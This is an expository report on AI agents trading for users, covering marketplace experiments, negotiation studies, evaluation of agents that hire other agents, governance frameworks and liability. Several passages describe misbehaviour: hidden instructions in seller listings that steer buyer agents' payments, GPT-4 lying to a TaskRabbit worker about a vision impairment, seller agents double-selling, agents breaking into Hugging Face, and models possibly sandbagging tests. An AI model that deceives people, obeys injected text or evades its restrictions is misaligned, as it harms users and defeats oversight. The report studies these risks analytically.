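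With ordinary search, the commercial models achieved higher welfare than choosing at random among businesses that sold the requested items, or choosing the cheapest of those businesses. The second comparison shows the value of asking about the extras, since a buyer that looks only at prices will often pay for a meal that doesn't meet the request. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum, which suggests that they had more trouble finding suitable businesses than choosing among them.

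Longer lists made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that extra conversations fill the model's input and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first. A directory that returned 100 customs agents could therefore be less useful to the importer than one that returned three good ones.

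### Sellers that lie

The researchers also let some businesses put deceptive text in their descriptions, as a dishonest provider might in its agent card. Some claimed false awards or invented satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or included hidden instructions for the buyer's model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the strongest hidden instructions in the restaurant market. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the deceptive business. False awards and invented claims of popularity also misled the small models.

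A seller's agent may also mislead buyers without being told to. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Of the deals the tested sellers agreed to, 15.4% were confirmed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described. When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent.

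The market's rules made double-selling easy because the platform didn't reserve an item once a seller accepted a buyer's offer. A platform that tracked stock could block many of these deals. It would be harder to track whether the broker had promised several importers the same hour of an expert's time.

### The first proposal usually wins

Bansal and colleagues tested in two ways whether buyers' agents favor the first option. In one test, they changed the order of three identical businesses in the search results, and the stronger models chose each position about equally often. In the other, they examined the order in which sellers' proposals arrived. Every model strongly preferred the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions.

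GPT-4.1 came closest to considering the alternatives. When hiring contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. This advantage of about 4.5 times is smaller than the paper's headline figure of 10 to 30 times, so that figure doesn't apply to every condition. The percentages match 9/15 and 2/15, so they may come from very few choices.

Suppose one broker replies within a second and quotes $150 using a template. Another takes ten minutes to read the product table and quotes $120. If the importer's agent pays as soon as it gets an acceptable offer, it will never see the cheaper one. The careful broker would then win more orders by replying faster, either by buying faster servers or by quoting before it reads the table, than by improving its work.

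The test gives weaker evidence about how much money buyers lose when their agents take the first proposal. If the proposals came from identical businesses, as in the test of search order, an agent that took the first one lost nothing. Welfare fell when lists were longer, which suggests that taking the first proposal can leave buyers worse off, but the researchers offer this link as a hypothesis.

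### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of those in that study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the first-proposal test with current models. The closest evidence, from related tests, is mixed.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels and repeated each choice with the order reversed. Five models, all small and open, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 took the hotels' features into account. But the models in *PriceBench* saw all the options at once. The stronger models in Magentic Marketplace also had little trouble choosing when they could see every option, but they had trouble waiting for offers that hadn't arrived yet.

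Other results suggest that being first still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly preferred earlier options. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced later opening offers from both sides, including those from agents that had no need to match it.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example of a seller's agent making the same mistake. Three buyers opened with bids of about $9 to $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the highest opening bidder and never approached a buyer who could have paid $40.11. In another run, after training, the agent first quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers. One then raised its bid from $10.45 to $18, and eventually to $32.50. The trained agent captured 84.7% of the available gain, compared with 1.5% for the untrained one. The gap may not be typical,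 since these are two selected transcripts, but they show that an agent can learn not to rely on the first offer.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

A buyer whose agent considers every offer may still pay too much if the seller has a better model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget.

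DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest bargainers. When weaker models bought from it, they paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bought from itself. When weaker models sold to it, they received about 7% to 14% less. The second range is the drop in sale price, although Zhu and colleagues call it a loss of profit. Since the wholesale cost stayed the same, profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

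Buyers lost little in this experiment, where everyone could see a retail price. That result may be less reassuring for the importer, because customs classification often has no list price for a weak buyer's agent to use as a reference point.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them for a week without asking for approval. In the market whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

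Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four versions, each employee had an equal chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees didn't know this.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About two more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
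| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average item sold for about $20, so the difference in price was 12% to 13%. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people whose agents got worse deals mostly didn't notice. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily happen by chance. With so few people, the comparison could only have detected a strong preference. Still, the participants could compare their results from all four markets before ranking them, while the importer would see only one price from one negotiation.

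Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help significantly. Anthropic found that aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices, which explained most of the difference. The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, so harder bargaining might have a different effect between companies. Anthropic sells both models, so it would benefit if customers paid for the more expensive one.

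### Revealing the user's limit

A seller's agent doesn't have to bargain well if the buyer's agent discloses its user's reservation price, the most the user would pay. Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked. Some sellers' agents then quoted a price close to the budget, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

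An agent that knows it has a generous budget may bargain less effectively even if it keeps the amount secret. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where another party pressed for private facts or concessions. In its example of a used-car sale, the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price and the seller's agent replies with the exact figure it was told to protect. On new test cases, the models that generally followed legitimate requests leaked a private fact in 18% of conversations and a private limit in 9%. Another group leaked in 1% but failed to carry out a legitimate request in 82%.

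Adding loyalty rules to the models' instructions shifted their position on this trade-off but didn't remove it, so models that leaked less also refused more. For example, an importer's agent that wouldn't tell the broker what the cutting board was made of would protect the firm's data but fail to get a tariff code. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone, so the company has an interest in this problem, but the results don't make such agents look especially good.

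Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured what current models do with exact limits. A seller with cost *c* and a buyer with limit *v* bargained over a price *p*. The score for a deal was:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

If the broker's cost is $100 and the importer's limit is $200, a price of $150 divides the gain equally and scores 1. A price of $180 scores 0.64, and no deal scores 0. The table gives average scores when the agents could exchange up to six messages:

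| Model on both sides | Agents know only whether a deal is possible | Agents know both limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Revealing both sides' limits in these experiments helped GPT-6 Sol divide the gain more evenly but badly hurt Grok 4.7. If only the importer's limit leaked, the broker would have the advantage, so the GPT-6 Sol results aren't a reason to disclose that limit.

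### Waiting for several offers

The simplest remedy for first-proposal bias is to stop the buyer's agent from paying until a deadline has passed. A broker that replied in a second would then have no advantage over one that took ten minutes.

Suppose brokers' quotes for equally good work are spread evenly between $100 and $200. The expected lowest of *n* independent quotes is 100 + 100/(*n* + 1) dollars:

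| Quotes | Expected lowest price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $150 |
| 3 | $125 |
| 5 | $117 |
| 10 | $109 |

Two extra quotes save $25 on average. The next seven save only another $16 and require the importer to contact seven more companies. The importer could limit what it discloses by sending a short description of the job first and the full product table only to the winner.

Even if the agent waits for several offers, the model may still favour the one it reads first. Ordinary software could reject unsuitable offers, then sort the rest by price or shuffle them before passing them to the model. The agent could also make the opening offer itself. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers' agents that named a price first got a lower average price for a camera than those that let the seller begin.

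### Private limits and fixed-format bids

Since instructions don't reliably protect a reservation price, the importer could keep it out of the model's input. A separate program would hold the $200 limit and block any payment above it. The model couldn't leak a number it never received, and a large budget couldn't lead it to settle early. But it would bargain without a walk-away price, and a seller's agent could infer something about the limit from which offers the program blocked.

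Developers can also restrict what the agents send each other. The instructions in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) divide each reply into a public part, with a quantity, a payment and a short message, and a private part for reasoning. The short message could still reveal an agent's price limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tells the buyer's agent never to reveal its limit, accept a price above it or lower an earlier bid. Software could enforce the price rules by checking each bid before sending it, and removing the free-text message would prevent the most obvious way of revealing the limit.

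A sealed-bid auction goes further, because each buyer and seller submits one number. Suppose three importers bid $180, $150 and $120, and three brokers ask $100, $130 and $160. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. The first two pairs trade at their midpoints, which are both $140. The third pair doesn't trade, because the $120 bid is below the $160 ask.

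Erdogan and colleagues tested this kind of auction. When agents knew only their own limit and how the participants ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact limits, the figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Agents that could see how much others might pay demanded too much, and profitable trades failed.

Agents can still be dishonest when the format is fixed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulation in which shopping agents reported their users' preferences and a formula divided ten products among them. An agent could sometimes do better by misreporting. Price is also easier to put in a form than quality, so an auction for customs codes would favour the cheapest broker unless the form included evidence of accuracy, such as a score on the importer's 20-product test.

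### When the agent's maker takes a commission

None of these remedies helps if the calling agent's maker gains from a bad choice. Suppose one broker charges $150 and pays the maker a $15 commission, while an equally good broker charges $140 and pays no commission. Steering the order to the first broker earns the maker $15 and costs the importer $10.

The marketplace experiments don't measure this problem, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. Still, the hotel test suggests that steering would be hard to notice. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms chosen ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini, even though no commission was involved. Eleven of the 23 models that considered the options preferred all five big chains to a comparable independent hotel, although location partly explained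 this. Kireyev found that brand preferences were no more similar among models from the same developer than among models from different developers, so the pattern doesn't suggest a company policy.

Requiring the maker to disclose commissions would give the importer a reason to get a second quote. But the importer uses an agent partly to avoid reading such notices, and a general statement like "we may receive payments from partners" wouldn't show whether a payment had changed this order. A notice with each order, giving the amount and the best alternative that paid no commission, would be more useful. It still wouldn't cover other benefits, such as profit from a broker the maker owns.

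A duty of loyalty would go further by legally obliging the maker to put the user's interests ahead of its own when the agent chooses a seller. Disclosing the commission would not be enough to justify sending the order to the $150 broker. An auditor could test compliance by giving the agent many pairs of offers and changing only which seller pays the commission. Choices that followed the commission would be evidence of steering. A maker might recognise the test, though, and real offers are rarely equal in quality.

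Such a duty would have a drawback, because commissions may fund agents that users get free. It also wouldn't change whom the remote agent works for. If the broker prefers a tariff code because it earns a fee for the permit, even a loyal calling agent can receive bad advice.

### How sellers' agents can help buyers

A seller's agent can still be useful to the buyer. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business may not list every option on its website, and that customers would otherwise have to phone to ask. The broker's agent could tell the importer at once whether the broker handles goods with built-in electronics, and asking ten brokers' agents would cost very little. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did better than price-only shopping partly because they could ask questions like this.

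*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the example of a customer hiring a caterer through a marketplace. The marketplace suggests caterers based on earlier feedback, and the agents then discuss whether each one suits the event. The paper's economic model also includes the information that purchases add to the market. Making questions easier to ask can change which businesses people try and review, so what helps one customer doesn't necessarily help everyone.

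Sellers may also respond by changing their prices. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market where half the renters had assistants that could cancel an unwanted add-on. The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day as long as sellers didn't change their behaviour. After the sellers adapted, mainly by raising the daily rate, $8.70 of the saving remained. About $5 of that came from lower bills and $3.70 from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis. Renters without assistants didn't pay detectably more.

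The sellers could have kept more of the money by making cancellation harder. In the tests of individual assistants, timely cancellation fell from 97% to 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. A customs broker could similarly let its agent take orders at any hour but handle disputed codes only by phone.

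## Whether capability evaluations should count the agents a system can hire

In 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. One task required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

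The researchers helped with some of the steps, and they judged the model ineffective at copying itself without help. But the episode raises a problem of scoring. A test of GPT-4 alone would have recorded a failure on the puzzle, while a test of GPT-4 with a TaskRabbit account would have recorded a success. A calling agent with a directory has the same option, except that it hires software. (Hiring here means sending a remote agent part of a task, whether or not anyone pays.)

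### What an evaluation sets a limit on

Developers test new models partly to decide which safeguards they need. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper limit on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk "in a particular deployment setting". The developer chooses the measure, such as the number of security holes a model plants in company code each month, and builds a similar task to test. The developer then tries to get the model's best performance on that task, which is called elicitation, and uses the results to estimate a limit for real use.

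A model can fail a test just because it had poor instructions or too little time. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which includes trying different prompts, training the model further and giving it tools. It is less clear whether they should also give it access to other companies' agents, which run on their own models.

An evaluation that doesn't count the agents a system can hire measures the limit of what the model can do alone, but the importer's agent can hire others. It could fail every question about chemicals and still deliver the right codes by hiring a specialist.

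Installed skills are easier to account for in an evaluation than remote agents. Nobody can test a model with every public skill, but an evaluator can keep the skills it does test from changing.

### An invented example

Suppose the importer needs customs papers for a shipment of cleaning products. The job requires finding the ingredients in the suppliers' documents and classifying the chemical mixtures. The model alone succeeds at the first part 90% of the time and at the second 10%. (These numbers are invented.) If success on one part doesn't affect the chance of success on the other, the model completes the whole job 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time.

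Now the model gets access to a directory. Half the time it finds a specialist with an 80% success rate on the second part. Otherwise it tries that part itself. Its success rate on the second part becomes (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 45%, and on the whole job 0.9 × 0.45 = 40.5%.

A person could also search the directory without the model's help. If that person completed the job 30% of the time, the model would raise the success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

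| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the model succeed alone? | 9% |
| How often does it succeed with the directory? | 40.5% |
| How much does the directory add to the model? | 31.5 points |
| How much does the model add for someone who has the directory? | 10.5 points |

The two additions come to 42 points, more than the total of 40.5, so they can't be the directory's share and the model's share. Success depends on both the directory and the model, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

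Preparing customs papers is harmless, but the same arithmetic would apply to a dangerous job, such as breaking into a computer network. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do such a job more than 25% of the time. Without the hired specialist, the model succeeds 9% of the time, so the developer could release it as it is. Counting the specialist raises the rate to 40.5%, and the developer would have to add the safeguards first.

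### The case for counting hired agents

The best reason to count hired agents is that the model will have access to them when people use it. A building contractor who can't do electrical work can still deliver a house with working lights by hiring an electrician, so judging him only by his own wiring would underestimate what he can build. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI system would not care which company's model did part of the job. On this view, the relevant figure is the 40.5% that includes the hired agents' work.

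*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) supports this view. It found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model seems safe on its own. It concludes that developers should test for misuse beyond single models and keep testing for as long as a model is in use, because any new release by another company could create new risks. The study concerned people who combine models deliberately, but a calling agent that searches a directory does some of the combining itself, so the user needs less skill.

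However, the success rate could exceed 40.5%, which is the average with the model's present ability to search. A user who already knew the specialist could put its address in the agent's settings, raising the rate to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If the directory had a second specialist that was equally good and made independent mistakes, a model that could recognise wrong answers could hire it whenever the first failed. At least one of the two would succeed 96% of the time, raising the overall rate to 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86%.

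An evaluator who wants a real upper limit on what the model can do must therefore assume that it finds the best agent available. But to learn how good that agent is, the evaluator would have to test a great many agents whose workings they can't inspect.

Counting hired agents also makes models look more alike. Suppose a weaker model succeeds at the two parts 20% and 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 2% of the time. Working alone, the stronger model succeeds 4.5 times as often. If both models can always find a specialist with an 80% success rate for any part they do badly, the weaker model hires for both parts and reaches 64%, while the stronger one reaches 72%. A supporter of counting would reply that this is useful to know, because a weak model with a good directory can be nearly as dangerous as a strong one.

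### The case for leaving them out

The same result can support leaving hired agents out of capability evaluations. If almost every model scores between 64% and 72%, the test measures the directory more than any of the models, and it doesn't help a developer decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

The specialist's provider is also better placed to test and guard it than the calling model's developer. The provider knows the agent's instructions and tools, sees incoming requests, and can refuse suspicious ones or close a customer's account. The developer can do none of this. If 50 developers all counted the specialist in their evaluations, they would report the same danger 50 times, even though the provider could reduce it for all of them with one safeguard.

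Counting the agents a system can hire could also make a developer responsible for other companies' decisions. A model that passed its tests on Monday could exceed the 25% limit on Tuesday, without any change by its developer, because another company listed a better chemicals agent. Withdrawing the model wouldn't remove that agent from the directory.

This argument depends on every provider testing its own agent, which is unlikely. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, described below, is relevant only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The people who led its drafting assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies. A small firm that sells a chemicals agent would almost certainly not be among them. It might rent its model from one of those companies, but that company's tests wouldn't cover the firm's private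 data and tools.

Even if every provider ran tests, each would see only its own part of the job. The specialist's provider might correctly conclude that classifying one mixture is harmless, and the calling model's developer might correctly report 9%, but nobody would have measured the combined system's 40.5%.

Providers could compare records to spot a dangerous job that someone had divided among them, but A2A makes this difficult. Lotfi and colleagues found that the protocol doesn't pass on the original caller's identity when one agent delegates to another, so two providers may not realise their requests came from the same customer. The case for leaving hired agents out of capability evaluations would be stronger if A2A passed on that identity.

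### Testing the skill of delegating

An evaluator could instead measure how well the model delegates by testing whether it finds a suitable agent, gives that agent the information it needs and notices when the result is wrong. These skills depend largely on the calling model, so its developer can test and change them.

An evaluator could include the agents a system can hire in a capability evaluation by using a closed directory of agents whose accuracy the evaluator already knows. Each model would use the same directory, so the scores would be comparable. The evaluator could also keep the agents fixed, which isn't possible with a live directory.

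The results can then go into a formula for the whole job:

*total* = *a* × [*b* + *f* × (*s* − *b*)]

Here *a* is the model's success rate on the first part, *b* is its own rate on the second, *f* is how often it finds the specialist, and *s* is the specialist's success rate. With the numbers above, the total is 0.9 × [0.1 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1)] = 40.5%. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Total |
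|---|---|
| None | 40.5% |
| The model finds the specialist 90% of the time | 65.7% |
| A specialist with a 95% success rate replaces the old one | 47.3% |
| The model leaves out essential facts in a fifth of its requests, so the specialist's rate falls to 64% | 33.3% |
| The model recognises wrong answers and can hire a second, equally good specialist | 47.7% |

In this example, better searching matters much more than a better specialist. A developer that tested only the model's own knowledge of chemicals could therefore release an update that greatly improved the model's searching without realising that the update had made the model more dangerous.

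The formula also makes the result easier to update. If a better specialist appears, the evaluator can test that agent and recalculate the total without repeating everything else. The evaluator can also calculate in advance how often the model would have to find a specialist for the result to cause concern. The total exceeds the developer's 25% limit once the model finds the 80% specialist slightly more than a quarter of the time, or the 95% specialist about 21% of the time.

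Redwood Research makes a similar proposal for changing conditions. Its analysis mostly assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and it suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods, with new tests as conditions change. The changes it discusses are better training methods and better software around the model. A developer can notice when these make a model on its own servers more dangerous, but it would get less warning when new agents are added to a directory, because those agents run on other companies' servers.

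A closed directory would also be safer. Sending part of a dangerous job to a stranger's agent would reveal the job to the provider, and the agent might carry out that part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI tightened its controls after some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. An evaluator under such rules couldn't let a model search a public directory, but could put a copy or an imitation of one inside the closed system.

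OpenAI already tests whether teams of its strongest models can reach the internet, escape their restrictions or contact agents they should be isolated from. The teams consist of OpenAI's own models, so these tests don't show what a model could do by hiring outside agents, but they are a precedent for testing several agents together.

Testing delegation has limits too. The formula assumes that the parts of the job are independent and that the model is equally good at finding every kind of specialist. A model might also search more carefully in a live directory than in an artificial one, or recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. Above all, evaluators can't tell how dangerous a model is from a high delegation score without a realistic value for *s*. A delegation test can't replace an estimate of the total, but it makes the total easier to calculate and explain.

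A developer could reasonably publish the 9%, the delegation scores and the 40.5%, along with the date and contents of the directory used to get the 40.5%. If it describes the result as a limit, it should also publish the 72% and explain that even this figure holds only until a better specialist appears.

### Total capability and added capability

So far, the developer has compared the model's total success rate with a fixed limit. It could instead measure how much the model adds to what people can already do. Jones and colleagues cite two groups of researchers who argue for judging a model by the risk it adds to its environment. On that view, most of the 40.5% is not added risk, because a person with the directory already reaches 30%.

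This comparison depends on what the person is allowed to use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has a "High" threshold for models that could help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats, and compares that help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for helping well-resourced teams develop new weapons of this kind, and suggests a comparison with a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

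Neither comparison would include today's directories. If a person with 2021 tools could do the invented job 5% of the time, the model and directory together would add 35.5 percentage points instead of 10.5.

Measuring against a fixed year prevents a gradual loss of caution. If each year's new model raises the success rate by ten percentage points, a comparison with the previous year will never show a gain of more than ten points, even though the rate will have risen by 50 points after five years. The drawback is that a new model can be blamed for something people could do without it. If the model in the earlier example were withdrawn, a person with the directory would have a success rate of 30%, not 5%.

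Added capability is especially hard to measure when several agents can do the same work. Suppose the directory lists two chemicals specialists that are equally good and equally easy for the calling agent to find. If one provider withdraws its agent, the other gets the job and the total stays at 40.5%. If both withdraw, the total falls to 9%. Each provider could truthfully claim that its agent makes no difference, even though the two together account for most of the total.

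Percentages can also hide a difference in speed. If the person can attempt one job a day and the system a hundred, the person succeeds 0.3 times a day on average and the system 40.5 times. The system's success rate is 10.5 percentage points higher, but it completes 135 times as many jobs. OpenAI's framework allows for such differences. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is that existing tools don't already make the same harm possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

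Anthropic's policy considers both the absolute risk its models pose and how much they add to the risk from other developers' models. The company promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its models add little. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that it adds little, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

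These rules would prevent a developer from reporting only the 10.5 points. They wouldn't settle whether the total should be 9% or 40.5%.

### What current frameworks require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring developers to count hired agents. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers models, not complete AI systems, but developers following it should consider the other software that people may foreseeably build a model into. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)", which covers an agent found in a directory.

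The requirements for testing are less direct. Developers must test a model in the way they expect people to use it, for example by giving it equivalent tools. They must consider integrations planned for the model, and known integrations of similar models if they can't rule out the same use. A developer that sells its model with a built-in directory search therefore has a strong reason under the Code to include a directory in its tests. If the importer privately connects the same model to a directory, the developer might never know. As more calling agents use directories, developers will find it harder to argue that they didn't expect such use.

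Developers must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each scenario. Someone planning a cyberattack could use a public directory as easily as the importer can, so developers would need a good explanation for leaving directories out of a scenario.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also compares the testing practices of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with this part of the Code. One company received credit for setting flexible limits on how much text its model could produce in cyber tests and for reporting whether any of five attempts succeeded. These measures bring out more of what a model can do alone, but they wouldn't reveal the difference between 9% and 40.5%.

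OpenAI's framework is also ambiguous, because its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a "tool-augmented model" can do without specifying whether another company's agent is a tool. A provider can offer the same specialist as a tool over MCP or as a remote agent over A2A. Counting the specialist in only one case would make little sense, because the provider's choice of protocol doesn't change what the model can achieve with the specialist's help.

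OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In May 2026, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* announcement said it was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds. OpenAI's November post says the company judges whether its protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access" at each stage. Access could include a directory, but the phrase doesn't commit OpenAI to testing one.

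Anthropic's thresholds apply to "AI systems", with no mention of agents from other companies. The threshold for new weapons depends on whether a team using the model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of leading human specialists. If the model got expert help from another company's agent, the team would still have done the work without recruiting anyone. Read literally, the threshold would therefore count the hired agent, though Anthropic may not have had this case in mind.

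| Framework | Wording that bears on hired agents | When the developer looks again |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Lists access to other AI systems as a source of risk; tests must match expected tools | After a material change in tools or use; at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for "AI systems" | Every three to six months; sooner for a significantly more capable or risky model |
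| OpenAI, version 2 | "Tool-augmented model" in one threshold | At each release that the framework covers |

All three schedules are slow compared with a directory, where a new agent can appear in minutes. Anthropic's rules for an earlier analysis apply to its own new models, so a new chemicals specialist could go unexamined until the next regular report. Under the Code, a developer must update its report if the model gains access to more tools and this seriously weakens the case that the model is safe. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must update the report before release. A stranger's new listing isn't a deliberate change by the developer, so the developer would only have to respond within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

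A full evaluation also takes time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. A developer that started again whenever a capable agent appeared might never finish, which is a practical reason to measure delegation separately and update only the specialist's score. But somebody would have to watch the directories for such agents, and none of the three frameworks gives that job to the companies that run the directories.

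## Who answers when a delegated task goes wrong

No evaluation will catch every mistake a hired agent makes, and someone has to pay for the ones it misses. Suppose the importer paid $150 for its 200 customs codes, and the broker's agent paid a chemicals specialist's agent $10 to classify the twelve cleaning products. Eight months later, the customs authority finds that two of the cleaning products have the wrong codes, and it fines the importer $6,000 because the importer's name is on the declarations.

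### Three companies and a missing column

The two codes depended on how concentrated the products were. The importer's table listed the concentrations, but the broker's agent left them out of its request to the specialist. The specialist's agent could have asked for the figures but assumed typical ones.

| | What it knew | What it may still have eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | The whole product table, but not that the specialist existed | Its own request and 200 codes with reasons |
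| Broker | The whole table and the choice of specialist | Its messages with both companies and its agent's logs |
| Specialist | Twelve products without concentrations, and probably not the importer's name | The broker's request and its own agent's logs |
| Directory | The broker's listing | Perhaps an old copy of the listing |

The importer can prove that it sent the concentrations, but not what happened to them next. Anyone with both requests could quickly find the cause by comparing them, but only the broker has both, and its agent made the first mistake.

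If the importer's own agent had dropped the column while using an installed skill, the accountant could have found the fault in the firm's log, but she would have had trouble finding anyone to pay the fine. The skill's author may have given it away for free, without any agreement with the firm. With a remote agent, the importer has worse evidence, but it has paid a company that it can make a claim against.

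### What a signed mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a companion to A2A, creates signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes purchases that a person approves on the spot and purchases an agent makes alone. In the second case, the importer's order would go like this:

1. The importer's agent drafts limits, such as up to $200 for customs classification. A program that contains no language model shows them to someone at the firm, who signs them. This is an open mandate. It names the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use it.
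2. The broker sends a signed offer of 200 codes for $150.
3. The importer's agent signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of the offer, so nobody can substitute a different offer later.
4. The broker's software checks that the offer is within the signed limits. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandate.
5. The broker and its payment processor return signed receipts.

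In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes and check that the receipts match the mandates. If the importer denied that its agent had permission to spend $150, or if the broker had charged $250, these records would probably settle the matter.

The importer's mandates and receipts would do little to settle the dispute over the fine, because they would look the same whether the codes were right or wrong. The Linux Foundation (2026), which says more than 60 organisations back AP2, describes mandates as evidence of a user's "consent to purchase", and the importer did consent to buy 200 codes.

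A mandate could prove more if the broker's offer included additional terms. AP2 doesn't fix the offer's contents, so the broker could promise to name any subcontractor and to cover fines up to a certain amount. The broker's signature would prove that it made these promises, but the importer would still need evidence that the broker broke them.

AP2 leaves some of the importer's other problems to future work or to other people. The current version doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, and it doesn't set a procedure for resolving disputes or a period for keeping records. If the broker paid the specialist through AP2, that would be a separate purchase, and the importer wouldn't automatically receive the records for it.

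### Passing authority down the chain

Part of the difficulty comes from how programs log in to each other's services. OAuth 2.0, one of the login schemes an agent card can require, assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who use OAuth 2.0 unchanged for agents end up letting the agent reuse the person's login or giving it a key with overly broad access. No widely deployed format carries a verifiable record of permission that has passed through several agents.

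*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two signed digital passes to the one that already identifies a user at login. One describes the agent. The user signs the other, which links the agent to the user and states what the agent may do and until when. The broker could then check that the importer's agent represents the importer.

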